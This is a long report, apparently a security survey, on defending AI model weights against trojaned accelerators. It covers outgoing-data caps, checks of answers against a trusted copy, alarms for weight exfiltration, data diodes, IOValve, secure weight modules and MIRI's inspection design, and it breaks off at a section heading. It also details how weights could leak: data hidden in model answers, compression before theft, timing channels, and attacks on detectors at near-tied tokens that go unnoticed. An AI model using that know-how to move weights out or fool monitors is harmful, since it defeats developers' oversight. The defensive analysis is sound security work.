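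Under "vendor-side supply-chain risks", they describe an attacker who tampers with hardware before it reaches the data center. They also apply their list of possible accelerator flaws to cases where somebody plants the flaw on purpose. They class these as systemic risks, meaning risks that come with the components a system relies on. They write that some systemic risks may fall outside the threat model for confidential inference, but they don't specify which.

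Pattern Labs and Anthropic's advice on systemic risks suits accidental flaws better than planted ones. They recommend that developers watch for newly disclosed vulnerabilities, install patches quickly and, at SL5, employ experts to look for unknown flaws. Those experts might find a trojan, and new firmware might be able to avoid triggering it, but a patch can't remove it from the chip. They also leave the links between accelerators out of scope and treat the accelerator as a single device, so they don't consider what one compromised chip could learn from the rest of a cluster.

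One interpretation of RAND's requirements for models that need SL4 or SL5 is that the key service itself must run inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. This guards against a hijacked cloud account. But if that environment is on the accelerator, the key, the most valuable secret in the system, would sit on the chip that a supply-chain attacker most wants to alter.

### Fewer parts to inspect

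The best argument for confidential computing against hostile chips is that it leaves inspectors fewer components to check. Without it, host processors, network cards and management controllers may all be able to read unencrypted weights, and a trojan in any one of them could be enough to leak the weights. With a design like Ascend-CC, only the accelerator can read them unencrypted.

A laboratory that can afford to take apart 20 chips can examine two of each type if ten types handle unencrypted weights. If an attacker has altered 10 percent of the chips of one type, the two samples of that type have a 19 percent chance of including an altered chip. If only the accelerator handles unencrypted weights, the laboratory can examine 20 accelerators, and the chance rises to 88 percent. These figures assume that the laboratory recognizes the alteration when it sees it.

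That assumption is hardest to satisfy for an accelerator. It has far more transistors than the chips that drop off the list, and its security features add processors, firmware and keys that inspectors also have to understand. Gu and colleagues had to work out what the H100's security processors do from patents, driver code and intercepted messages, and they couldn't always tell which processor did what. Confidential computing would help inspectors more if vendors published how it works. Gu and colleagues ask Nvidia to explain at least the registers that the host can still read.

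Attestation can also support inspection. A developer could X-ray an accelerator, record its identity, and later use attestation to confirm that the chip in the rack is the same one. This would expose a swap during shipping or installation unless the attacker had copied the chip's key. Nertney and Mandakolathur claim more broadly that hardware vendors' checks give customers confidence that nobody could meaningfully modify a chip in transit without detection. That is reasonable for counterfeits and altered firmware, but a change that leaves the key and the firmware intact would pass these checks.

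Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes confidential computing as something to use "as part of a security system" for model weights. If the accelerator is hostile, that system also has to include equipment outside the chip that limits how much data can leave.

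## Can a limit on outgoing data protect weights from a compromised chip?

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, while a stolen password can be sent almost instantly over nearly any connection. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed using the size of the weights to protect them. If a developer limits the total data its servers can upload, attackers might be unable to get the weights out even after taking over every server.

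Control SC-7(10) of the draft SL5 standard requires hardware at the boundary of each weight enclave to limit outgoing data to a fixed number of bits per second. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to monitor the traffic and search it for hidden messages.

The device that enforces the cap only counts bits, so it doesn't have to tell stolen data from legitimate data, and it works equally well on encrypted traffic. The limit would hold even if every chip inside the enclave were hostile, provided that all outgoing traffic passes through the device and the device counts all of it, including acknowledgements and error reports.

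### How long a theft would take

The time an attacker needs to get the weights out is

T = S / (f × B)

where S is the size of the weights in bits, B is the cap in bits per second, and f is the share of the cap that the attacker can use.

A trillion parameters at 8 bits each come to 8 × 10^12 bits. If outgoing data were capped at 1 megabit per second, an attacker who used the whole cap would need about 93 days to send out the weights. Staff would notice, because there would be no capacity left for the model's answers. An attacker who used only 1 percent of the cap would need about 25 years.

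The right value for f depends on how well the attacker can hide data in ordinary text. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that up to a tenth of the text can carry hidden data, because published methods hide about five bits in a word that takes 40 bits to send. At that rate, the theft would take about two and a half years. A cap set far above normal traffic gives the attacker spare capacity, so developers should set it close to what they need.

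RAND's suggested ceiling of 5 percent of the weights per year is much stricter than 1 Mbit/s. For this model, it is about 13,000 bits per second, and stealing all the weights would take 20 years even if the attacker used the entire allowance. Sending one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes about 17 bits, so the ceiling would allow only about 750 tokens per second.

The formula also assumes a single boundary. If a developer keeps copies of the same weights in ten enclaves, each with its own 1 Mbit/s cap, an attacker with hostile chips in all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in about nine days. The draft calls for a cap on each enclave, so a developer would need to divide a single total cap among the enclaves.

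A longer theft also gives the developer more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day, so the attacker has a (1 − 0.001)^T chance of finishing a theft that lasts T days. That is about 91 percent for a 93-day theft and about 0.01 percent for a 25-year one. They acknowledge that the fixed daily chance is a simplification, since an attacker who sends more data should be easier to detect.

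### Internal research and public services

The cap in the draft SL5 standard depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to use other controls when the weights aren't much larger, which is often the case for a large public service. A service that sends a million tokens per second needs 17 Mbit/s, enough to transfer the weights in the example in under six days.

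A LessWrong commenter raised the same problem with Greenblatt's proposal, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The commenter estimated that if an attacker hid 128 bytes in each user session, a 0.64-terabyte model would take about 550 months to leak at 10 million sessions a month, but five and a half months at a billion. A reply said that a leading company's total outgoing data was probably of the same order as the size of its best model's weights, and that the method depends on this. The draft SL5 standard assumes a wider gap between the two.

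Images, sound and video narrow the gap further. Brown and colleagues estimate how much data a typical user receives per day. They assume that an attacker controls the accounts of 200,000 of a service's 100 million daily users and can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Their example model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The table shows the results of their formula, which works like the one above, with and without the 32-fold compression they assume.

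| What users receive | Data per user per day | Time to leak, uncompressed | Time to leak, compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.24 megabits | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| Text and images | 12 megabits | About 4 months | About 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 243 megabits | About 6 days | About 4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 9,243 megabits | About 4 hours | About 7 minutes |

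A developer can avoid much of this by keeping the language model on its own servers, letting only text out, and turning the text into speech or pictures on other machines. Brown and colleagues suggest such a separation. The tighter cap would then not cover the models that produce the speech and pictures, but these are usually smaller and less valuable.

Internal research fits the cap better than a public service does. If 2,000 researchers each receive 200,000 tokens a day, the traffic averages about 0.08 Mbit/s, well under a 1 Mbit/s cap. In the draft SL5 standard's design, any data leaked in those tokens would also end up on the air-gapped SL5 Network, and the attacker would still have to get them out of the building, whereas a public service could deliver them straight to the attacker's account.

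But AI agents doing research read and write far more than people do. If 10,000 agents outside the enclave each receive 50 tokens per second from a model inside it, they need 8.5 Mbit/s, enough to send out the weights in about 11 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers. If that reasoning makes up 90 percent of the tokens, the traffic drops to 0.85 Mbit/s and the theft takes about 109 days. They also suggest that the protected model could send out only high-level experiment plans for less capable models outside to carry out.

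### Checking answers against a trusted copy

Developers can also make a theft take longer by reducing f. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, do this by recomputing some of a model's answers on a trusted server. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one using random numbers, which software generates from a starting number called a seed. A second server with the same weights, prompt and seed should draw the same token. If the first server sent a different one, that token may carry part of a hidden message.

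If n tokens would pass the check at a given position, an attacker can convey at most log2(n) bits by choosing among them. That is 17 bits if any of 131,072 tokens would pass, one bit if only two would, and zero if only one would.

An attacker still has some leeway because accelerators don't always add numbers in the same order, and the rounding differences occasionally change which token is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left more than one token possible at about 2 percent of positions. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, their check reduced the information an attacker could send undetected to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. For a one-terabyte model and about a terabyte of outgoing data per day, the minimum time rises from about one day to more than 200 days. For the example million-token service,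 it rises from under six days to about three years.

This limit applies only to attackers who want to stay hidden. Others can still use the whole connection and hope to finish before anybody responds, so the cap determines how long the developer has to react. The developer could also hold back answers until they pass the check, but that would delay every user.

A developer can check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1 percent of messages carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. Checking a message also takes less compute than generating it, because the server can process finished text in one pass, typically three to ten times faster than writing it token by token. If the attacker can predict which messages the developer will check, they can send the stolen data in the others.

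### Telling theft from rounding errors

Harmless mismatches make it hard to turn the check into a usable alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In honest traffic, only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens differed, but 41 to 87 percent of complete answers contained at least one mismatch. An alarm set to go off at the first token rated "dangerous" under Rinberg and colleagues' categories did so in at least 98 percent of harmless streams of 250 answers. This counts against the simple alarm more than against Rinberg and colleagues' limit on leaks, because they left developers to decide how to combine suspicious tokens.

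Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine evidence across answers. Rounding errors mostly change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, so a mismatch is more suspicious when one token had a clear lead. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, rises when an answer contains more suspicious mismatches than honest traffic would produce, and falls when it doesn't. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. In honest traffic the score isn't expected to grow, which limits the chance of a false alarm to one in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5 percent for errors in measuring the honest mismatch rate brings the limit to 1 percent. The guarantee requires later prompts to resemble those used to measure that rate, and an attacker who chooses the prompts might be able to violate this condition.

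The new alarm caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could change tokens only at near-ties, and some of these attacks went undetected for all 250 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the alarm never caught an attack that leaked 0.03 bits per token. At a million tokens per second, that attack would still take about eight years to leak the weights in the example.

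A hostile accelerator that also draws the tokens might know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues' strictest design keeps the secret used to generate the random numbers on a separate trusted system, which releases the number for the next token only after the server has committed to the previous token. This would add a step to generating each token.

The trusted server is also a problem if the chips are suspect, because it needs its own copy of the weights and enough computing power to run the model. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the server is honest, but if its accelerators have the same trojan as the ones it checks, they could approve stolen data. They suggest protecting the server with confidential computing or running several independent servers. Using different hardware, such as another supplier's accelerators or ordinary CPUs, would probably be a better defense against hostile accelerators.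 But it may round numbers differently, which would produce more harmless mismatches among which an attacker could hide data. The server can at least have its own very tight limit on outgoing data, since it only needs to report whether an answer passed.

### Shrinking the weights

An attacker can also reduce S by compressing the weights before sending them. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to run fast and be usable immediately. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list, so the attacker only has to send the list and the position of each match. It then repeats this on the remaining error, up to four times. Afterwards, the attacker briefly trains the restored model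 to recover its performance.

Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They call this 16-fold compression, although the figures work out at about 14-fold, or 7-fold for a model stored at 8 bits. They then repaired the model by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data. The repaired model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing, so the repaired model's abilities came from the compressed weights.

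The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent when compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter, though Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens. They also compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, and found that the restored weights were close to the originals. But they didn't test whether the model still worked, and small average errors in the weights don't guarantee that it would.

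The table shows how compression affects the trillion-parameter example. The last row assumes the untested Llama result would carry over to a much larger model.

| Bits per parameter | All of a 1 Mbit/s cap | 1 percent of a 1 Mbit/s cap | All of a 17 Mbit/s cap | 0.5 percent of a 17 Mbit/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93 days | 25 years | 5.4 days | 3 years |
| 1.15 | 13 days | 3.6 years | 19 hours | 5 months |
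| 0.1 | 28 hours | 4 months | 1.6 hours | 2 weeks |

A developer who sets the cap from the stored size of the weights could therefore overestimate how long a theft would take by a factor of seven or more. A small trojan probably couldn't do the compression alone, because grouping the weights takes a lot of computation. The attacker would need to control software on the cluster as well, or build a much larger circuit.

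Brown and colleagues tested three responses. Training a model to make its weights harder to compress increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, worked less well than they had hoped, because an attacker can use standard matrix methods to put the pieces back into a common form. The researchers recovered one layer this way, although rebuilding a whole model was much harder. The third response was to hide a 128-bit label in the weights, recording where and when the developer used that copy. The label doesn't slow a theft, but it could help investigators trace one. It survived a small amount of further training, but the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could remove it deliberately.

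### The limiter's own chips

The formula covers only the contents of the traffic, but a hostile chip can also leak data through the timing of packets, much as a hostile encryptor could. At one bit per packet, 1,000 packets per second would leak up to 1,000 bits per second. This adds little to a 1 Mbit/s cap, but it is fast enough to leak a key.

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean et al., 2025) closes this channel with a separate network device that sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals. If the machine has nothing to send, the device sends dummy data, so an observer always sees the same pattern. With the device in place, fine-tuning two Llama 3 models took 2.1 to 4.1 percent longer, and another test produced answers 1.4 percent more slowly. The slowdown is small partly because the machines in a training cluster already exchange data in regular patterns.

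IOValve runs on a BlueField, an Nvidia network card with its own processor, memory and storage. Lee and colleagues trust this hardware and leave physical attacks out of their threat model. But the card is a complicated device to trust, and in a cluster of Nvidia accelerators, Nvidia would supply both the suspect chips and the card meant to contain them. The card also shares internal connections with the host and its accelerators, so Lee and colleagues had to restrict access to it to stop the host from slowing its traffic. A separate box at the end of a network cable would avoid this problem.

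A device that only enforces a cap, passing on a fixed number of bits per second and discarding the rest, might need thousands of transistors instead of the tens of billions in an accelerator. A factory with old equipment could make it, and a laboratory could compare every layer with the design. An enclave might need only two, so a developer could order 100, take 50 apart and install two of the others at random. If an attacker had altered five of the 100, the laboratory would have about a 97 percent chance of examining at least one of them.

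The 97 percent doesn't help if the laboratory can't recognize the change, or if the attacker altered the design files. A second limiter from another supplier would protect against both. So would a slow cable behind the first limiter, because even a compromised limiter can't send data faster than the cable allows. The cap applies only to outgoing traffic, so data can still enter the enclave quickly, for example through a data diode.

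### What the cap doesn't protect

A compromised chip could leak small secrets almost immediately, even under a limit on outgoing data. Using 1 percent of a 1 Mbit/s cap, it could send a 256-bit key in about a fortieth of a second. Ten megabytes of training code, which could contain many of a developer's best ideas, would take just over two hours. Checking the model's answers for hidden data doesn't help much. At 0.03 bits per token, a rate that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect, leaking a key would take about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers.

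To use a stolen key, the attacker would still need an encrypted copy of the weights from elsewhere, such as a backup outside the enclave or a drive in transit. Data can also bypass the limit on drives, in radio signals or through patterns in the power supply, so the limit has to be combined with guards and shielding.

Legitimate answers also reveal information about the model, and the cap would do little to stop a competitor from training another model on them. Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets to protect because of this risk. Brown and colleagues note that such copies usually perform much worse than the original.

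Like an air gap, the cap doesn't stop a hostile chip from corrupting results or shutting down. Checking answers against a trusted copy could reveal some wrong results, and Rinberg and colleagues expect developers to use this check to find ordinary faults as well. But it covers only a finished model's answers, and a chip that corrupts a training run would produce bad weights that both servers then use. All outgoing traffic also has to pass through the limiter, so an attacker who can switch it off can cut off everyone who depends on the enclave.

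## Which cluster designs assume that some chips are hostile?

A limit on outgoing data protects one boundary, and several groups have designed whole servers and data centers around such boundaries. Of the four designs most relevant to hostile chips, only one clearly treats the accelerators as untrusted. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and is meant to let rival states check each other's data centers. The other three address different threats, such as hacked software or physical tampering, but some of their protections would still work against a hostile accelerator because other equipment provides them.

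### RAND's secure inference data center

In August 2026, RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 facilities. Two years earlier, RAND had judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It now believes that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 center for running models, but not for training them.

RAND's design divides the facility into strict partitions. In general, each part of a partitioned system handles only the data it needs. For example, the part that receives users' prompts doesn't need the weights, so a trojan in its network cards could read the prompts but not the weights.

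A data diode lets traffic flow in only one direction. In a simple optical diode, the sending side has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving side has a sensor but no laser, so data can't flow backward whatever software either side runs. The receiver can't send the delivery confirmations that ordinary network protocols expect, so the sender has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once.

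If one diode carries prompts to the accelerators and another carries answers out, a hostile accelerator can send data only through the answer diode, where a separate device can limit the rate. The diode doesn't check what the answers contain, so the accelerator could still hide pieces of the weights in them.

RAND also wants mathematical proof that the protocols between partitions are correct. Such proofs are particularly useful against hostile chips, because a trojan could send a guard device a malformed message that exploits a bug in the device, and testers can try only a small share of all possible messages. A proof covers every message, provided the factory built the guard device as designed.

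Finally, RAND wants engineers to carry the security requirements down to purpose-built circuits with as few features as possible. RAND's published summary doesn't specify whether these circuits include the accelerators, or whether the design trusts their manufacturers. A new accelerator takes years to develop, so a center built today would probably use commercial ones and use purpose-built circuits only in the devices between partitions. In that case, the diodes would restrict where a hostile accelerator could send data. RAND also lists integrity as a goal, but the summary doesn't explain how the center would detect an accelerator that gives wrong answers.

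RAND acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most purposes. It recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software also helps against trojans, because an attacker has fewer ways to deliver a trigger, but it would be difficult for a company that updates its models and serving software every few weeks. RAND advises beginning detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that its confidence rests on the individual technologies rather than on a working center.

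### How far mathematical proof can reach

Formal verification works best on small programs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. The code for a guard device between two partitions could be that small, but a complete software system for running AI models could not.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, expect that AI coding agents will make such proofs take much less work. One project they suggest is a verified network that guarantees a given machine cannot upload more than a set amount of data. They have runaway or compromised AI agents in mind, but the guarantee would apply equally to a hostile accelerator in that machine, as long as the network equipment was sound.

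The paper, written mainly by staff of RAND and the security company Irregular, is based on interviews with more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, followed by an expert workshop. Among the most important priorities for AI security, the participants ranked confidential computing fourth, a secure weight module eighth and formal verification ninth. None of the three was among the ten most cost-effective.

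These rankings are weak evidence about hostile chips, because the participants were judging AI security as a whole. Gekker and colleagues disclose that one of them co-founded Watertight AI, a startup whose products fit closely with the recommendation on formal verification. Independent reviewers checked the paper for this kind of bias.

### A module that keeps the weights inside

RAND's 2024 report modeled the secure weight module on the hardware security module. Gekker and colleagues describe what building one would involve. The encrypted weights enter once, after the module has proved its identity. After that, only prompts go in, and only answers and a few signed error reports come out. The module has no operating system, driver or general-purpose instruction set that an attacker could use to request a copy of the weights.

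Inside, an accelerator would run only the operations that a model needs. Its memory would have two regions, one for the weights, which the module writes once, and one for inputs, intermediate results and answers. Fixed paths would carry the weights to the arithmetic circuits but never to the second region. A separate monitor would report a fault if the chip did anything invalid.

This would stop malicious software but not a malicious factory, which could insert a trojan that adds a path between the two memory regions that isn't in the design. A monitor on a separate chip from another supplier might detect the extra traffic. Gekker and colleagues call the monitor independent but don't specify who should make it. If it is on the same silicon, the factory could alter it too.

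Even then, a trojan could send out stolen weights only through the model's answers, radio signals or the power supply. Gekker and colleagues propose returning only the most likely tokens instead of full probabilities, withholding the model's reasoning, adding a little noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. These measures are mainly meant to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model from its answers. They would also slow a leak from a hostile accelerator, provided that a different chip applied them.

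Gekker and colleagues consider formal verification impractical for ordinary processors with billions of transistors, but they hope that a dedicated inference chip would be simple enough for it. Yet they describe the module as effectively a full GPU in a tamper-resistant box. Both can be true only if most of a GPU's complexity comes from features that inference doesn't need, and nobody has shown this for a chip fast enough to run a frontier model.

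Size is another problem. A one-terabyte model doesn't fit in the 288 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia Rubin accelerator, so it would need at least four accelerators and protected links between them. The memory chips would also have to go inside the box, so their manufacturer would become part of the trusted computing base.

No complete module exists. Leading firms have estimated that tamper resistance against the strongest states needs another 18 months to four years of development, and Gekker and colleagues think a finished module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping the slowdown from the module below 10 percent, but nobody has a device to measure it on.

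MIRI, in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, raises the more radical idea of a chip with one model's weights built into the circuit, so that it can't run anything else. This would leave a defender who worries about trojans worse off, because the developer would send the weights to the factory as part of the chip design, and an attacker there could copy them without altering any chips.

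### A network card as the guard

IOValve is the only one of the four designs that its inventors have built and measured as a complete system. It sends a constant stream of packets to hide any pattern in the traffic. Lee and colleagues designed it to let a company process secret data on rented machines with software it doesn't trust. Earlier systems tried to confine such software inside the processor, but programs there share caches and memory, and one program can signal to another by slowing it down. IOValve instead puts the boundary around the whole machine, which connects to the outside only through one network card.

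The machine leaves outgoing data in a buffer in its own memory and never sends anything itself. At regular intervals the card copies the data into memory that the machine's processor can't reach, encrypts it and sends it on. The card also installs the machine's operating system, can reset the machine at any time, and ignores the machine's attempts to change the card's settings.

Only the data owner's software and data go in, through the card. The card sends out only encrypted packets, and only to the owner's computers and to machines on a list that the owner has approved. The owner has to trust the card, the rest of the hardware and the building's physical security.

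Lee and colleagues justify trusting the hardware by noting that few employees work in a data center and that guards and cameras watch them. This is a reasonable reason to discount tampering on site, but it doesn't cover chips altered before delivery.

Much of IOValve would still work against a hostile accelerator, which has no network connection of its own and would have to pass its data through the card like any other part of the machine. It could hide stolen weights in the results, but those go only to the owner. The weak point is the internal connection that the accelerator shares with the card. Lee and colleagues configured the card to withstand a hostile processor that follows the connection's rules, but a trojan could break those rules, for example by posing as a different device.

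The protection also doesn't extend beyond the approved list. If the owner runs a public chatbot, its answers have to go to people who aren't on the list, and IOValve doesn't inspect them. Lee and colleagues leave corrupted results and shutdowns out of their threat model.

The main parts of the program on the card come to just under 2,000 lines of code, few enough to verify formally. The Linux system and Nvidia software underneath are much larger. In tests, a molecular simulation took 3.4 to 5.1 percent longer, a slightly larger slowdown than for fine-tuning.

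### Checking a rival state's data center

MIRI's proposal assumes much less trust. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, for example, each would want proof that the other was complying. The inspecting state wouldn't trust any chip in the data center, and the owner wouldn't trust any device the inspectors brought in, since it might be designed to steal the weights. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that both sides have the strongest attackers in the world.

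Cankaya advises against even trying to make a processor that both states could trust. One reason is that researchers have demonstrated a trojan that changes only the dopants, the impurities that give each part of a transistor its electrical properties. The trojan adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so a laboratory that compared photographs of a chip with its design files could pass an altered chip. Cankaya considers such a trojan nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also reports that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

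The proposal therefore puts trust in simple optical parts that both sides can inspect, and has mutually distrusting computers check each other.

1. A splitter, made by fusing strands of glass fiber together, copies all traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers to a monitoring device called a network tap.
2. The tap turns the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that reveal nothing about the contents, and sends only those to the inspectors. The owner keeps the traffic itself.
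3. A second splitter shows the owner everything the tap sends. The owner calculates the same hashes independently and confirms that they match.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room with at least three computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party.
5. Each computer repeats the original work and checks it against the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

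The computers in the sealed room also need fast accelerators to repeat the work, and nobody has to trust these either. A small trusted device gives the accelerator the inputs but not the answer the owner reported, then compares the two answers itself. A hostile accelerator therefore can't simply return the expected answer.

All this fails if data can get around the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which Cankaya wrote during a three-week research sprint, surveys ways this could happen. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips sent 300,000 bits per second by radio at very close range, and 100,000 through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. With added hardware, sound has carried about 17 million bits per second through six centimeters of steel.

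Physics limits each of these channels. The maximum rate is

C = W × log2(1 + S/N)

where C is in bits per second, W is the range of frequencies available in hertz, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. With a range of 1 gigahertz, keeping C below 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Metal enclosures weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. The inspectors know the jamming pattern, so their own sensors can subtract it and still hear a hidden transmitter. Cooling water can carry sound and electrical signals, so MIRI suggests letting it fall through open air in a transparent tank, which breaks the path.

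MIRI would accept leaks of a few kilobits per second, because a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak at 5,000 bits per second.

Much of this has only been proposed. Network taps are commercial products, and researchers at Rice University have built a programmable switch that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Cankaya has reproduced an AI model's calculations exactly on different hardware, but only for a model with 4 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have built the complete system or measured how much it would slow down a cluster.

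### What carries over to protecting weights

The most useful idea for a developer worried about trojans is how the owner handles the inspectors' tap. The tap is a hostile chip that reads confidential traffic, but the owner can tolerate it because they know exactly which hashes it should send, and any other output shows that something is wrong. The tap could still signal through timing or small changes in its light, so the owner receives the hashes on their own equipment and resends them at regular or random times.

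A developer could apply the same rule to accelerators by releasing an answer only after other hardware has produced the same one. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research design in which a small chip repeats a processor's arithmetic and holds back its output until the results match. The prototype chip took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. But it guards an ordinary processor, and repeating all the arithmetic of a large AI cluster would require a second cluster. A developer would probably check only a sample, or use the checks on finished text that Rinberg and colleagues describe, which need less computation.

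Splitters, diodes, shielding and the trick of withholding the expected answer also carry over directly. Other parts of the plan fit less well because they were designed for a state under inspection. Random checks are enough to deter such a state, since it loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once. A thief needs to steal the weights only once, and discovering the theft afterward doesn't undo it. Cankaya's taps also only record traffic for later, while a developer needs to stop stolen data on the way out.

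The tolerance for small leaks is dangerous for the same reason. At 5,000 bits per second, a 256-bit key leaks in about a twentieth of a second. The rates also add up across server groups that hold copies of the same model, as they do across several capped enclaves, so 200 such groups would together leak 1 megabit per second. An attacker would need nearby receivers to pick up the signals, which is hard in a guarded building but not impossible for a state.

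Weight security and treaty verification also depend on each other. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), monitoring how states use a model requires keeping its weights at a few known sites, with security that the other side can check. Inspectors watching the official data centers would not see a stolen copy running elsewhere.

### The four designs compared

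The table assumes that an accelerator is hostile and that all other equipment works as designed.

| Design | Use | Leak | Corruption | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's secure inference data center | Inference only | Diodes restrict where data can go, but answers could carry weights | A stated goal, but unclear for a hostile accelerator | Not a stated goal |
| Secure weight module | Inference only | Limits on answers hold if a separate chip applies them | A separate monitor might catch some cases | No protection |
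| IOValve | Inference | Holds against people watching the network, but not against people who receive the answers | No protection | No protection |
| IOValve | Training | Holds unless the attacker controls an approved machine | No protection | No protection |
| MIRI's retrofit | Inference | Shielding limits hidden signals, and taps record other traffic for later checks | Repeating random samples finds frequent errors | No protection |
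| MIRI's retrofit | Training | The same, but with a much larger area to enclose or much faster links to tap | The same, but errors can spread through the weights first | No protection |

The shutdown column is nearly empty because equipment at the boundary can block bad output but can't replace lost computing power. For that, a developer needs spare accelerators without the same trojan. Some of these designs add new points of failure, since a broken diode or network card can cut off healthy machines. A passive splitter avoids this problem because light still reaches its destination if the tap behind the splitter fails.

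### Why training is harder

A cluster that runs a model has to send out little besides text. MIRI estimates that a group of several hundred accelerators could serve customers at thousands of tokens per second each with only a few gigabits per second of outside traffic. The links between accelerators within a rack are far faster. VentureBeat's comparison of Nvidia's racks lists 1.8 terabytes per second for each Blackwell accelerator and 3.6 for each Rubin accelerator. At the Rubin speed, a one-terabyte model could cross a single accelerator's links in less than a third of a second.

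For inference, a developer can leave those links alone and draw the boundary around a small group of machines. Training often spreads one model over thousands of accelerators in many racks. After each step, the accelerators combine the corrections they have calculated for every weight. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, that is two terabytes per step, so any limit loose enough to permit training would also let a full copy of the weights through. Cankaya concludes that a boundary for training may have to enclose the whole cluster. A hostile accelerator could then move stolen data freely anywhere inside the boundary.

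Training also changes the weights at every step, which rules out some of the protections designed for inference. A module that writes its weights only once can't be used to train them. A developer also can't check a result against a fixed trusted copy, because the correct weights keep changing. To repeat a step, the developer has to save the weights, the training data and the order of the calculations for that step.

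A wrong result does more lasting damage during training than during inference, because it goes into the weights and affects every later step rather than spoiling one answer. Suppose that 1,000 groups of accelerators each calculate a correction and the cluster uses the average. To move the average by 0.001, one hostile accelerator has to make its group's figure wrong by 1. A developer might notice such an outlier, but a trojan could instead make smaller changes over many steps.

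If a developer repeats 1 percent of all steps on different hardware, a trojan that alters a single step has a 99 percent chance of escaping notice. If it alters 100 steps, the developer has about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. A careful attacker could also hide the changes among harmless rounding differences, just as an attacker can hide stolen data among them in a model's answers. Cankaya's method of reproducing the exact order of the calculations would remove these differences, but it was demonstrated on running a model rather than training one, and the software was slow.

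Because the weights change constantly during training, a hostile accelerator that leaks them slowly would collect pieces from different steps, and these might not work well together. The attacker can avoid this by waiting until training ends.

IOValve slowed fine-tuning only slightly, which is the best evidence that a cluster can train models while containing its chips. But Lee and colleagues tested it on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuning needs far fewer machines than training a frontier model from scratch. For the largest training runs, the air-gapped network in the draft SL5 standard is still the most developed option. A developer could train a model there and then carry the weights to an inference center like RAND's, ideally after a separate device had encrypted them, so that no accelerator chose the key.

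## Is any developer or cloud company known to build this way?

The air-gapped training network and the partitioned inference center are mainly proposals. To be a public example of building for untrusted chips, a company would have to both state that its accelerators or network switches might be malicious and run a cluster designed to limit those chips' ability to leak or corrupt the weights or stop the work.

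Both conditions matter. A company that names the threat but does nothing to limit it has no defense against it. If a company limits outgoing data because it fears hackers, those limits may also restrain a hostile chip, but the company has little reason to close routes that mainly a hostile chip would use, such as a signal hidden in the timing of packets.

Anthropic doesn't describe a cluster that meets both conditions in its safety policy, its published roadmap or its 2025 account of how it protects weights. The best-known systems from Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google don't meet both conditions either, at least as the companies describe them. Apple's threat model comes closest because it includes attackers who tamper with servers before delivery, but Apple built its system to protect users' data.

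### What Anthropic commits to

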